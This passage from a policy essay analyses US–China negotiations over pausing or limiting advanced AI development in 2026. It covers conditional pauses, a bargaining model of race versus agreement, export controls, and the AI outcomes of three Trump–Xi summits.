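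The United States would actually halt for as long as China did, and China could leave within weeks if the terms began to hurt it. China would still be behind, but the gap would stop growing, which matters most if AI is about to start improving itself. For a longer pause, China would probably insist on the same ceiling for both countries instead of a freeze that starts on the same day for both.

A conditional offer would also test Bessent's claim that the United States can't pause because China won't. The Center for American Progress points out that, on an optimistic reading, Chinese cooperation could change his mind, while on a pessimistic one he would find another reason not to pause.

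Conditional pauses have been fragile. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but no treaty bound them. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union suddenly began a large series of tests in September 1961. It must have been preparing them during the pause. AI companies could prepare in the same way, by collecting chips and planning their next training runs, so they would all be ready to race each time a pause came up for renewal.

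The pause might never begin, because each country can wait for the other. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did so has had no practical effect for this reason. A fixed starting date helps, but the governments would also have to agree on what counts as matching, such as whether China must only stop training its largest models or also stop distilling American ones. With the inspection methods available in 2027, either government could mistakenly believe that the other had broken the deal. Short periods reduce the harm from such mistakes but create more occasions to make them.

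### Why a stronger position can make a deal harder

Pressure can give a country bargaining power but also make it less willing to offer acceptable terms. As a rough illustration, suppose the two countries are bargaining over shares of control of advanced AI, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 40% in a race and 10% under an agreement. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning a race that ends safely, racing is worth 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, to it. An agreement that gives it a share *x* is worth 0.9*x*, so it will want at least 60%.

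| American chance of winning a safe race | Smallest share the United States would accept | Smallest share China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 27% |
| 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 60% | 7% |

Suppose throttling raises the American chance from 60% to 90%. A purely calculating Chinese government would then settle for less. But if Goldstein and Salib are right that China will refuse second place, it will not accept less than half. The United States would have agreed to an equal split before the throttling but would not afterwards, so throttling would have eliminated the only deal China would sign.

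The result depends on how dangerous the leader thinks a race would be. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 55% or more, the United States would do better with an equal share than with a race it was certain to win. If a race were no more dangerous than an agreement, each country would demand a share equal to its own chance of winning. If the Americans then put their chance at 80% and the Chinese put theirs at 50%, their demands would add up to 130% and no agreement would satisfy both. A threat to throttle supplies is therefore most useful to a government that already fears a race would end in catastrophe even if it won.

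The present American government is unwilling to accept equal terms. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His estimate is well above the six to nine months that the tests suggest. If he overestimates the lead and doubts the danger, he has two reasons to refuse equal terms.

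Pressure also affects how China sees the offer. Chinese officials already describe calls for a slowdown as a way to preserve American dominance, and new chip restrictions make that easier to believe. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further even as it asked for a dialogue on AI, and Washington did tighten them in November. To China, an offer of equality from a country that is cutting off its chip supply might look like a trick to stop Chinese companies before they catch up.

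The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* takes the opposite view and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure. It argues that the Chinese government has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but is not very willing to make strong commitments or keep them. If so, concessions would be wasted, and so would pressure for a broad agreement, because China might sign and then cheat. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* argues that the United States has the leverage for a deal, but a conversation it describes in Beijing suggests that leverage may not help much. When its author mentioned that the Americans and Soviets had eventually coordinated on nuclear weapons, his Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

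To make equality believable, the United States would have to offer something it couldn't easily withdraw. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with AI powerful enough to trample others could assure them that it wouldn't. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. But developers can't yet reliably make models follow such documents, and a rival would need to check that the model in use was the one it had been promised. The paper suggests that an agreement among several countries might allow stronger commitments than one country could make alone.

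A president's promise to relax export controls is also credible only if he has the power to keep it. GZERO Media expected Congress to add new controls to the annual defence bill, which was likely to come up for a vote in December. A president can't quietly drop controls that are written into law, which makes a threat more credible but makes it harder for him to offer relief in return for a deal.

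### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the first summit, in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from groups other than governments. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

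The dialogue planned for September took place, although one report had denied that it would. On 21 September the state news agency Xinhua reported that the Chinese and US teams had discussed AI during consultations on trade, and it called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

Trump received Xi in Washington later that week. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The meeting resulted in a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The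 Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Neither government announced a limit on development, and Trump ruled one out for the United States. He told reporters on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Center for American Progress had hoped for five results from the September meetings. It got the incident channel and a date for further talks, but the governments did not announce a working group on pacing, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a commitment to publish safety research or a joint statement on loss of control.

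The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on chips, but the leaders were still friendly. They hugged, and Trump spoke of a "very special relationship", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies still had to keep their lead. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

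Trump went further on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump probably doesn't mean a limit on capability, though guardrails could include one. In his speech in Shenzhen that week, he opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026).

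So far, the two governments have agreed only on measures that don't slow either country's AI progress. Such agreements seem possible even under considerable pressure, since the governments agreed on military AI three days after the November restrictions. Whether a mutual slowdown would be possible under the same pressure is unknown, because neither government has publicly offered the other equal limits. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce, which limits how far either can restrict the other's supplies, expires on 10 January 2027.
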